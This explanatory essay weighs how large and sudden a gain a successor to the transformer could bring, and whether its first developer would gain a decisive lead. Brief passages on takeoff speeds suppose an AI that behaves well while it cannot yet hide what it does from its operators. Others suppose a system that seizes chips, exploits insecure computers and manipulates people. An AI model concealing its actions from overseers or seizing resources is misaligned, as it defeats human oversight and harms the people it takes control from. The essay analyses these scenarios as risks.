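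A subtler complaint is that language models can solve problems but cannot invent the concepts that make new problems solvable. In the publication Transformer, Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, compares them to a net that has small holes however densely it is woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with explicit networks of concepts. It reported that its system had proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two Transformer journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar. Scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades. The example shows how hard it is to tell invention from recall. Byrnes's experiment would distinguish them better, because it would remove the concepts from the training text.

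The objection about continual learning has held up best through 2026. Both benchmarks test a model on separate tasks, with a fresh start on each, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model would be better at a job after six months than on the first day. The objection that models need too much training data also remains open. The scores don't measure how much text a model was trained on, and a rival that reached the same score with a thousandth of the text would be a major advance even if it could do nothing new.

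## How large a gain a new architecture brings, and how soon one might come

A design that learned as much from a thousandth of the text would also need far less computation to train. The gain from a new architecture is usually measured by how much computation it saves, which can be roughly converted into years of progress.

### Turning a gain into time

If the old method reaches a certain error with $C_{\text{old}}$ operations and the new one reaches it with $C_{\text{new}}$, the compute-equivalent gain is

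$$G=\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

A lab that keeps the old method can still reach the same error by waiting until it can afford a training run $G$ times as large. If training runs grow by a factor of $g$ every year, the wait in years is

$$t=\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

At a growth rate of 5 times a year, a tenfold gain equals $\ln 10/\ln 5$, or about 1.4, years of growth. Estimates of the growth rate differ somewhat, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.1 times a year for notable models.

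| Gain | Worth at 5× growth a year | Worth at 4.1× growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 4.9 years |

Olmo Hybrid's 1.5- to 2-fold savings are therefore worth three to five months. The same gain would be worth more time if computing power grew more slowly. For example, if the computing power used in training runs only doubled each year, a tenfold gain would be worth 3.3 years. This conversion leaves out savings in memory and running costs, which are the main attraction of many hybrids.

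### What the transformer was worth

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure the transformer's gain using other researchers' published results. It fitted a statistical model to data on 103 transformers and 127 other networks, mostly recurrent ones, then compared the errors the model predicted for each kind of network at the same size and with the same amount of training text.

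The paper uses a gain of 7 for the transformer and about 20,000 for all improvements in methods over nine years. Because gains multiply, the transformer's share is the ratio of their logarithms, $\ln 7/\ln 20{,}000$, or about 20%, which is nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a gain of 60, which would raise the share to about 40%. Both estimates use a single gain for training runs of all sizes.

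Gundlach and colleagues tested whether a single number is enough. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, on the same web text in pieces of 128 tokens. The LSTMs had one layer, because a second made them worse. For each design the team then fitted the lowest error it could reach with $C$ operations:

$$L=1.9+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$, which measures how quickly the error falls towards its floor of 1.9, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows how the gain depends on the LSTM's budget:

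$$G\;\propto\;C_{\text{old}}^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C_{\text{old}}^{\,0.28}$$

Each tenfold rise in the budget therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by $10^{0.28}$, or about 1.9. The measured advantage rose from 7.9 at an error of 5.3 to 29 at an error of 4.4, a factor of 3.7. An LSTM needs about 100 times as much computation to get from the first error to the second, so the formula predicts a factor of $1.9^2$, or 3.6.

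| Where the comparison is made | Gain over the LSTM | Worth at 5× growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 5.3 (measured) | 7.9 | 1.3 years |
| Error of 4.4 (measured) | 29 | 2.1 years |
| Training budgets of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 | 2.7 years |
| Training budgets of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 | 3.6 years |

The last row is very uncertain because it assumes a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 60,000 times what the team's largest transformer needed. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the exponents into a large error in the gain. The team estimates that all improvements since the LSTM together bring a 3,360-fold gain. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, the estimate would be 485-fold, and if it were a quarter larger, 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured errors at 10¹⁶ operations.

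The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. The short pieces of text probably favored the LSTM, because a transformer's direct access to earlier tokens matters more in long documents. So the experiments give good evidence that the gain grows with scale, but only a rough idea of how large it became.

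### How it compares with other improvements

Most changes to the transformer since 2017 have brought much smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues gave one transformer the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and training schedule of an early model, and its exponent barely changed (0.089 against 0.093). Each individual change they tested brought a gain of less than a factor of 2. The separate gains for every step from the LSTM to a modern transformer multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 because the gains overlapped.

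The team concludes that algorithmic progress consists of long periods of small refinements and a few rare jumps. It extrapolates that the switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain at 2023 budgets, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a reason to search for a successor, since more years of refinement may not add up to another gain that large.

Mixture-of-experts layers, the partly active feed-forward networks used in the Switch Transformer, may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant gain of 2 for them, taken from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers with higher estimates, one of 7 at 10²² operations and the other of 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but both papers found that the gain grows with scale. If the papers are right, a change to one component of the transformer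 has already been worth a year or more.

Better text can matter as much as better design. Dwarkesh's essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) describes an experiment that combined a model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. With 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvement brought a gain of 12.0 from better text and 3.7 from better models. All the recipes were transformers, so the 3.7 is the gain from refining one architecture, not from replacing it. The essay also warns that these runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and that much of the work on models served to make larger runs possible.

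### Why a large gain can look small in a small test

A twofold gain is hard to see in a comparison of errors. With the transformer's exponent, doubling the computation lowers the removable part of the error by only $1-2^{-0.093}$, or about 6%. An unlucky choice of training settings can easily hide a difference that small. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM without dropout, a standard safeguard against memorising the training text, its error fell from 6.5 to 5.9. The removable part fell by 13%, about twice as much as doubling the computation would lower a transformer's.

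A gain that grows with scale is harder still to find. Suppose a successor improved on the transformer in the way the transformer improved on the LSTM, with an advantage that grew 1.9 times for every tenfold increase in budget, but that it started from further behind. If its gain were 10 at 10²⁶ operations, smaller tests would give these results:

| Budget in operations | Gain over the transformer |
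|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| 10²² | 0.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 10 |

A gain below 1 means that the new design needs more computation than the old one. A university group that tested this design with 10²⁰ operations would find that it needs about five times as much computation as a transformer, and would abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but have no example of such a design. The transformer isn't an example, since it was already far ahead of the LSTM in their smallest-scale comparisons.

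Extrapolating from small tests is risky too. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for how model size and the amount of training text should grow with compute. Under that rule, ten times as much compute calls for a model about five times as large but less than twice as much text. A 2022 study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models used to derive the first rule. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute, a larger gain than many architectural changes bring.

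### How suddenly a successor would appear

If researchers find a scale-dependent design early, its benefits arrive gradually. With computing budgets growing fivefold each year, an advantage like the transformer's grows by a factor of $5^{0.28}$, or about 1.6, each year. The transformer's benefits arrived gradually because nobody in 2017 had the computing power to use most of its advantage.

A later discovery could bring gains more abruptly. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. Leading labs already have the computing power. In the hypothetical case above, a lab that tried the design at 10²⁴ operations would see a gain of almost 3. With its next run, at 10²⁶, the lab would gain 1.4 years of progress in one step.

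However, rising budgets also make such a design harder to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM today, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. A successor should be similarly obvious once labs routinely run tests large enough to reveal its advantage, unless nobody thinks of it or builds a working version. A jump of several years therefore requires an idea that is very unusual or useless in all but the largest runs. It seems more likely that the gain will be modest when a lab first notices it and grow over the next few years.

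### Estimating the date from the transformer's age

Alexander estimates how soon a successor will come from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose the transformer's dominance lasts $T$ years in all, it has already lasted $a$ years, and today is a random moment within that period. The fraction $a/T$ is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The transformer lasts at least $t$ more years when $a/T$ is no greater than $a/(a+t)$, so

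$$P(\text{at least }t\text{ more years})=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so this rule puts its chance of lasting another $t$ years without a successor at $9/(9+t)$. That gives a median estimate of nine more years and a 25% chance of a successor within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same rule gives a median of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

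The rule's weak point is its assumption that today is a random moment in the transformer's lifetime. People ask when the transformer will be replaced because something prompts them to, such as the arrival of hybrids or a fear that scaling will stall. The rule leaves out that information, along with the dozens of rivals that have failed to clearly beat the transformer and the number of people now looking for a replacement.

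Alexander's list of landmarks is too short to test the rule. It goes from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark by about 1985 and given a 21% chance that it would take until 2010 or longer. That forecast was poor but not absurd, and historians could choose different landmarks.

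The rule also implies that the chance of a successor arriving in any given year falls as the transformer ages. The yearly rate is $1/(a+t)$, which is 11% now and would be under 6% in nine years. Alexander doesn't really believe this, and expects faster progress than Lindy's law implies because there are more AI researchers than ever and AI systems will soon help them. Someone who thinks researchers have already found the easy ideas would expect the rate to fall faster than the rule implies. The table starts from the same 11% and varies how the rate changes afterward.

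| Yearly rate of discovery | Chance within 3 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as Lindy's law implies | 25% | 9 years |
| Stays at 11% | 28% | 6 years |
| Doubles every 3 years | 38% | 4 years |
| Halves every 3 years | 21% | None, because the chance never exceeds 38% |

The three-year chance changes fairly little, while the median ranges from four years to never. So Alexander's 25% is a reasonable starting guess if one accepts the initial rate of 11%, but that rate is based only on the transformer's age. His nine-year median and his claim that it is an upper bound are much less reliable. His estimate is also for an advance as revolutionary as the transformer, and a twofold gain from a better hybrid could come much sooner.

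### Bets and forecasts

Two computer scientists, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, have a bet on the narrower question of whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the record on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market, put the chance at 64% in April 2026, up from 56% in August 2025. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a nearly identical question, stood at 98% in October 2025, though only 19 people had made a forecast.

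With less than three months left, a surprise winner is unlikely, so most of the remaining doubt is probably about whether hybrids count as "Transformer-like" and how the judges will treat closed models. The outcome of the bet may therefore be very weak evidence about whether a better design exists.

Another play-money market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, has a longer horizon. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In February 2026, traders put the chance that the first AGI will be a transformer at 44%. The market's definition counts linear attention as attention, so on a natural reading even a hybrid such as Kimi K3 would count as a transformer. Traders therefore saw a substantial chance that the first AGI will depart further from the transformer than today's hybrids do, though play-money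 bets are weak evidence of considered opinion.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in 2026, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", according to Marcus in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman expected it to bring a gain as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers, and suggested using AI to look for it.

Marcus reads this as a retreat from the belief that scaling is enough, which goes further than the quoted words. Altman seems to expect a better architecture while also expecting the present one to keep improving. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that at Stanford he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided".

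Altman's prediction of a gain as large as the transformer's is also imprecise. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, such a gain could mean a factor of 8 in a small experiment or more than 300 in a large one. The smaller gain equals 1.3 years of growth in computing power, and the larger equals more than 3.5 years. Altman gave no date and named no candidate, so his prediction mainly shows that the head of a leading lab thinks the search is worthwhile.

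### Searches run by AI systems

AI systems have already started searching for new architectures. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, the most extensive published attempt. In each round, a language model proposes a new form of linear attention and writes the code for it. Other parts of the system train the network, correct errors in the code and analyse the result, and the next proposal draws on that analysis. The system can also consult notes on about 100 research papers.

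ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, an earlier version of Gated DeltaNet without the fading gate. It ran 1,773 experiments with networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them passed its tests for improvement on DeltaNet. The team selected about 150 to train at 340 million parameters, and 105 of those achieved what it calls state-of-the-art results. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

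The best of the five networks averaged 52.01% accuracy on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba-2, a leading human design. It therefore beat DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points, nearly three times Mamba-2's margin. Most of this gain came from tests that the system had used during its search, where the network led DeltaNet by 1.5 points. On six new tests, it led by only 0.25 points. One of the other four finalists scored below Mamba-2.

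Xu and colleagues stress that the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. This shows that more computing power produces more designs that beat a fixed baseline, but not that the designs keep getting much better. Their main comparison also includes no full-attention transformer, so it can't show whether the system found a successor to the transformer. The team used a language model to classify where the ideas came from, and it traced about half to the human literature. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, and extends the method to training data and training algorithms.

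Later searches have used stronger models. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as signal filtering and dynamical systems, and let them build on each other's results. After 80 rounds and 63 trained networks, the best design was Context-First DeltaNet, which adds a single vector to the recurrent layer's usual table of stored values. The vector holds information useful for every query, and the table stores only what the vector fails to predict.

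The team compared it with its starting point, Gated DeltaNet-2, at two sizes. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error.

| Change from Gated DeltaNet-2 | 150 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 3.1% lower | 1.9% lower |
| Common-sense questions | 0.3 points lower | 1.9 points higher |
| Finding facts hidden in a text | 4.0 points higher | 0.4 points higher |

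The new design was slightly better overall at the larger size, but its advantage in finding hidden facts had almost disappeared. The search also couldn't depart far from existing designs, because the agents could change only the recurrent layer. The number of layers, their width and the feed-forward network stayed fixed.

AI systems have also sped up the training of existing designs. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Google's AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one calculation, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An agent using a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy cut the time to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%. This 11% cut is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12, or less than a month of growth in computing power. Dubach expects such systems to speed up the search for the transformer's successor, but these examples are the kind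 of refinement that Gundlach and colleagues found to bring small gains.

Each of ASI-Arch's exploratory runs took roughly 10¹⁷ operations. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was already 8 to 29 times as efficient as the LSTM at budgets of about that size or less. An advance that large would have been obvious in ASI-Arch's runs, so its results are some evidence that none lies close to today's linear attention. They are almost no evidence about designs that do worse than the transformer in small runs and overtake it only in very large ones, because the search discards those designs in its first round. To find one, a lab would have to keep testing designs that look worse than what it already has, using thousands of times as much compute per test.

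## The argument that the first developer would gain a decisive lead

A design that overtakes the transformer only in very large runs could put its first user years ahead in one step. Some writers go much further and expect the first developer of a successor to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The new design is enormously better than the old one.
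2. The improvement comes suddenly, without a long period of weaker versions.
3. Rivals cannot copy the design in time.
4. The leader can turn better AI into power over its rivals.

All four have to hold. If rivals copy a huge and sudden improvement within weeks, for example, nobody ends up in control.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leader's head start over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff. In past technology races, the head start was typically between a few months and a few years. *AI Takeoff* defines the takeoff as the period in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to enough ability to control the fate of civilisation. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

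If the leader has a six-month head start and takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes more than five months before its rival begins. If takeoff instead lasts three years at a steady pace, the rival is five-sixths of the way through when the leader finishes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson that AI takeoff would be very short. He thought a small team could build a program that improved its own code, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention would help with others, as gears led to the steam engine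 and the steam engine to the railway. An inventor in such a world would depend on so many other people's work that getting far ahead would be hard.

Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, also expects a small group to make the breakthrough, but his argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. He expects somebody to discover a learning algorithm like the brain's, probably in 5 to 25 years. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become far better than people at almost everything. That might take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

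He explains the difference from other forecasts with a rough formula of Bostrom's:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of further improvement}}$$

According to Byrnes, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for the next few years of AI, assumes that the same progress takes millions of person-years of research. A thousand researchers would need a thousand years to do just one million, so a fast takeoff in that scenario requires AI systems to do most of the work. Byrnes instead argues for a fast takeoff on the grounds that little research is needed. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years.

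### Chips that already exist

Proponents expect the lead to come suddenly largely because of hardware overhang, meaning that the world already has far more computing power than a new method needs. The transformer had no such reserve in 2017, but a more efficient successor could use the data centres built for transformers from the start.

Byrnes guessed that training a human-level system would take about 2 × 10²² operations. A cluster that completes a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days does 10²⁴ a day, so it could finish Byrnes's run in about half an hour. A commenter on his essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000, and at that rate the run would cost about $13,000. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system once they knew how, and that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

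By these numbers, the mind that Byrnes imagines training on one gaming card would need more than six years at 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable speed for a good card. He expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips, which would take about two months at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each. That run would still be cheap, and governments would find it almost impossible to track.

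Memory may be a bigger obstacle. Another commenter points out that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If a machine needed one byte for each, it would need 100 terabytes of memory, about 3,000 times as much as a 32-gigabyte gaming card has. A machine may need far fewer connections, but nobody knows.

The overhang also depends on whether the successor runs well on existing chips, which are best at large matrix multiplications. If a brain-like algorithm relied on other operations, its inventor and everyone else might have to wait for new hardware.

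### How large could the jump be?

Byrnes's thousandfold saving isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because the two systems he compares can't do the same things. He compares GPT-4 with a system that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. Byrnes believes no language model will ever do this, however large.

The difference matters because a lab using the old method can catch up with any finite gain, but it can't catch up by waiting if the old method can never reach the new one's abilities. If computing power grows fivefold each year, a gain of a factor of 1,000 takes a little over four years to match, and ordinary improvements in methods shorten the wait. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes quotes three estimates by other people, which imply that the computation needed for a given result falls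 by a factor of about three to four each year. At a factor of three, the lab would gain a factor of 15 annually and catch up in about two and a half years.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes doesn't defend his belief that language models will hit such a limit, though he wrote in 2025 that people would find out quite soon. Language models have since become much better at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Playing those games is still far from running a company, but each ability that language models gain leaves a smaller advantage for the first developer of a successor.

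The record of finite gains only modestly supports the premise of an enormous jump. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain in the hundreds for the transformer only by extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, six years after it appeared. No single change they studied produced a gain close to 1,000-fold when it was new.

Hanson's picture of many small innovations doesn't fit this record well either. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the MIT FutureTech group that ran the study, reports that most of the innovations tested account for less than 10% of the total improvement when the group extrapolates to recent budgets. A few large changes produced most of the improvement, as Yudkowsky would expect. But their benefits grew over years as labs bought more chips, which is closer to the gradual process Hanson described. A small group with little computing power would have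 seen only a fraction of those benefits.

All of this evidence concerns systems that learn to predict text, and Byrnes expects a different kind of system. In a note he added to his essay in July 2026, he argues that language models went through a long series of improvements because they depend on data and computing power, and that a brain-like method wouldn't share this dependence. Forethought also sees the role of scale as weak evidence against projecting future algorithmic progress from past progress. So a jump of 1,000 looks unusual given the record, but the record doesn't rule it out.

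### Worse versions usually come first

The best-known argument against a sudden jump is in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would also transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as large. The developer of the first superintelligent system would therefore face rivals that already had very powerful AI.

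Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued about the essay. Yudkowsky agreed that worse versions usually exist, but said that they often have almost no effect. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. An hour before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but still had little use.

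The arithmetic shows why. If each neutron leads to $k$ new neutrons on average, then a single neutron leads to

$$k^n$$

neutrons after $n$ generations. With $k=0.99$, a thousand generations leave an average of 0.00004 neutrons, so the reaction has died out. With $k=1.01$, they produce about 21,000. A change of 2% in the reactor's main property makes the difference between nothing and an explosion or a power source.

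Yudkowsky gives other examples of a small addition making a large difference. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, added only a little to known techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. He knows of no earlier cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have never travelled a tenth of the way to the moon.

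He also thinks some thresholds lie outside the technology. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does would probably still be caught by its operators, so it has good reason to behave until it can hide everything. And if approval takes months, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves patients almost no time. Weak AI could therefore have little effect on the economy until a much stronger system found a way around the obstacles.

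Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule and considers the chimpanzee comparison the best argument for a sudden takeoff. But he expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly, because developers try to make AI useful, whereas evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that evolution still got from an ape to a human with relatively few genetic changes. He concludes that some small changes to a mind must bring a great many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

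That answer shows that such changes are possible but doesn't show much about how likely developers are to find one. Neither man counts how often inventions have behaved like reactors and how often they have improved gradually. Physics explains why a reactor has a threshold at $k=1$, but nobody has found a comparable threshold for learning algorithms, so Christiano's rule is the better default, especially for a successor that labs can compare with the transformer on the same tasks. The rule is weaker for a new way of learning, because the early versions may not be able to do those tasks.

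### Would anyone notice a half-finished successor?

A critic in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* applies Christiano's argument to Byrnes's scenario. The critic argues that researchers will have an inefficient version of the brain-like algorithm before they have the complete one, and that a lab with a large cluster could make up for the inefficiency with more computation. The critic expects that, well over a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

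Byrnes's own numbers make this plausible. If an early version were a thousand times less efficient than the final one, it would need 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is as many as GPT-4 took and which today's leading labs could easily manage. Hardware overhang, which is supposed to make the jump sudden, would then spread it out by letting a large lab benefit from the crude version years before a small group could run the refined one.

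Byrnes replies that a crude version would do nothing worth scaling up. A new method gets little money or attention until it does something language models can't, and he thinks a brain-like system would have to be almost complete to do that. Until then it would look like probabilistic programming, a niche method that does well on a few tests and has some enthusiastic supporters. Such a method could remain obscure for longer as language models improve.

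He also compares it with AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little extra work to go far beyond it. AlphaZero learned without human examples, so there was no reason for its progress to slow near the human level.

The critic draws a different lesson from the same family of programs, estimating that going from skilled human play to clearly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only Go, went from a rating of about 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human player, to about 4,000. On the standard rating scale, a 1,600-point gap means the stronger player should win about 9,999 games in 10,000. These figures can mislead, however, because the final version used a bigger network and trained for much longer.

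At fivefold growth a year, a lab that already uses all its computing power would wait between two and three and a half years for that increase. A lab with a few thousand times more computing power than it needs would not have to wait. So the Go results support a sudden jump only if the first version to reach human level takes very little computing power to train, which the critic disputes.

Developers could also combine an unfinished method with language models. The critic suggests adding far more imitation of human work than any brain uses, which would make weaker versions useful sooner. Byrnes imagines a woman whose brain made her repeat whatever she heard others say in the same situation, and thinks this would get in the way of understanding. He adds that researchers already know about the brain's other learning methods, such as temporal-difference learning, and use them where they help.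 Recurrent layers support the critic's view, though, because developers put them into hybrids even though they could not replace the transformer alone. Somebody would probably try the same with pieces of a brain-like algorithm, if the pieces work outside the whole.

A second commenter argues that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful innovations, perhaps 20, because evolution changes a brain in small steps and tends to keep those that help. Researchers might find a few and get a weak or very expensive system, then spend years on the others. Byrnes answers that a part can be useful to an animal without helping a machine do anything language models can't. Another participant adds that people may not find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed steam engines gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works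 until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes also challenges anyone who expects a slow takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let a new method become impressive but then hold it back for years, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Memory, speed and the number of copies wouldn't be bottlenecks, because developers can buy more of each. He thinks researchers who understood the brain's general method could also find any missing details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. The critic proposes efficiency as the bottleneck. The first system might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and reducing that to the brain's level could take years, as refining language models did.

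The critic has the stronger argument about what labs would do with a promising but inefficient method, because labs have the chips and a strong motive to try it. Byrnes's best point is that labs might not recognise the method as promising if it lost to the transformer in every small test. A sudden jump therefore requires the early versions to look worthless at every scale anyone tries, and the finished version to need little compute.

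### Simple inventions that came late

Another common objection is that someone would already have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields with a lot of money at stake, but gives examples of simple ideas that people missed for a long time. These include wheeled suitcases and the torpedo bat, a baseball bat with more of its wood where players tend to hit the ball, which became famous only in 2025. He also mentions Bitcoin, arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which ended decades of confusion.

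These examples answer the objection by showing that an idea can be simple, valuable and undiscovered, but they don't show that its discoverer gets a lead worth having. Wheels made suitcases better but gave no luggage maker power over the others. Bitcoin came from one person or a small group and had almost no economic importance in its first years. Its published code also let anyone start a similar currency. The chain reaction led to a decisive weapon, but only after a government project that took several years and employed more than 100,000 people.

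Deep learning, another old idea that succeeded late, is a closer parallel. Byrnes notes that it was a neglected field as recently as 2012. GPT-4 came 11 years later, and rivals could follow most of that progress in published papers. Byrnes expects the next change to go faster because the data centres and trained engineers now exist. That is reasonable, but even at four times the speed, it would take nearly three years, longer than the two years he allows.

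An enormous and sudden jump is still possible, but it requires an unusual combination of conditions. The new method must do things that language models can't learn to do at any affordable size, its unfinished versions must look useless, and the finished version must run well on existing chips.

### What the other two premises need

Even this combination would not give the first developer a decisive lead if others could do the same a few weeks later. In Byrnes's scenario, researchers publish their small experiments, so much of the method could be public before anyone understood its importance. The claim that rivals can't copy it in time therefore needs evidence about how long important designs have stayed secret and how long competent groups took to rebuild them. Those times have to be longer than the time the leader needs to use its advantage, which could be a week or several years.

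Byrnes argues that a lead could become power through opportunities that nobody has yet exploited, such as profitable trades, badly protected computers and people who are easy to manipulate. A far more capable system could exploit many of these at once, and the first to seize many chips could use them to seize more. Supporting this premise would require evidence that such a system could overcome rivals defending themselves with weaker AI, and that factories, laboratories and armies wouldn't slow it down too much. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and didn't come to rule the world, which is a reason for caution about the premise.

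The argument also depends on the advantage belonging to the developer. Byrnes thinks it would probably belong to the AI, because he doesn't believe anyone knows how to make a brain-like system care about what its makers want. A company that built one could then be among the first to lose control. The argument therefore also needs evidence that people can direct a system much more capable than themselves, including one that keeps learning after they have tested it.

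## How quickly rivals could copy a new architecture

A leader that needs a year to turn a better design into power gains little if its rivals have the same design after four months. The record since 2017 suggests that rivals might catch up that quickly. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI built the best-known products on it. OpenAI later released a model trained to reason with a new method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months after that. But neither case involved a secret architecture, which could take longer to copy.

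### What a rival can copy, and how

A rival can copy a design, including the know-how for training it, or only the abilities of one trained model. Copying only the abilities gives the rival a good model now but doesn't make its next one cheaper to train.

| Channel | Does it carry the design? | Does it carry a model's abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes, as far as the paper goes | No |
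| Staff who move | Yes, including unpublished details | No |
| The product's behaviour | Only hints | No |
| Training on a rival's outputs | No | Partly |
| Released weights | The network, but not how to train it | Yes |
| Theft | Yes, if the thief takes code or notes | Yes, if the thief takes the weights |

A paper can describe an architecture very briefly. For example, the update rule of Gated DeltaNet fits on one line. Making such a rule work in a large model is harder, as MiniMax learned when its hybrid model's reasoning problems appeared only at large scale.

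Researchers who change jobs take practical knowledge with them, such as which settings failed and which small tests were misleading. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip, moves between labs and reconstruction from public information among the ways that methods spread. The inventor can also learn from its followers, because large labs hire from smaller ones and read the academic literature.

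A product reveals less about its architecture, but an outsider can still time its answers on short and long texts. A model that writes as fast after 500,000 tokens as after 500 is probably not an ordinary transformer, whose growing cache would slow it down. But sparse attention could produce much the same pattern, and timing doesn't reveal a model's update rule. Epoch AI similarly uses speed to guess that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full versions.

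The most useful information for rivals may be that a new design works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because a lab that knows something is possible will put more effort into doing it. If a design loses to the transformer in every small test, learning that it works at full size would remove rivals' main reason for giving up on it.

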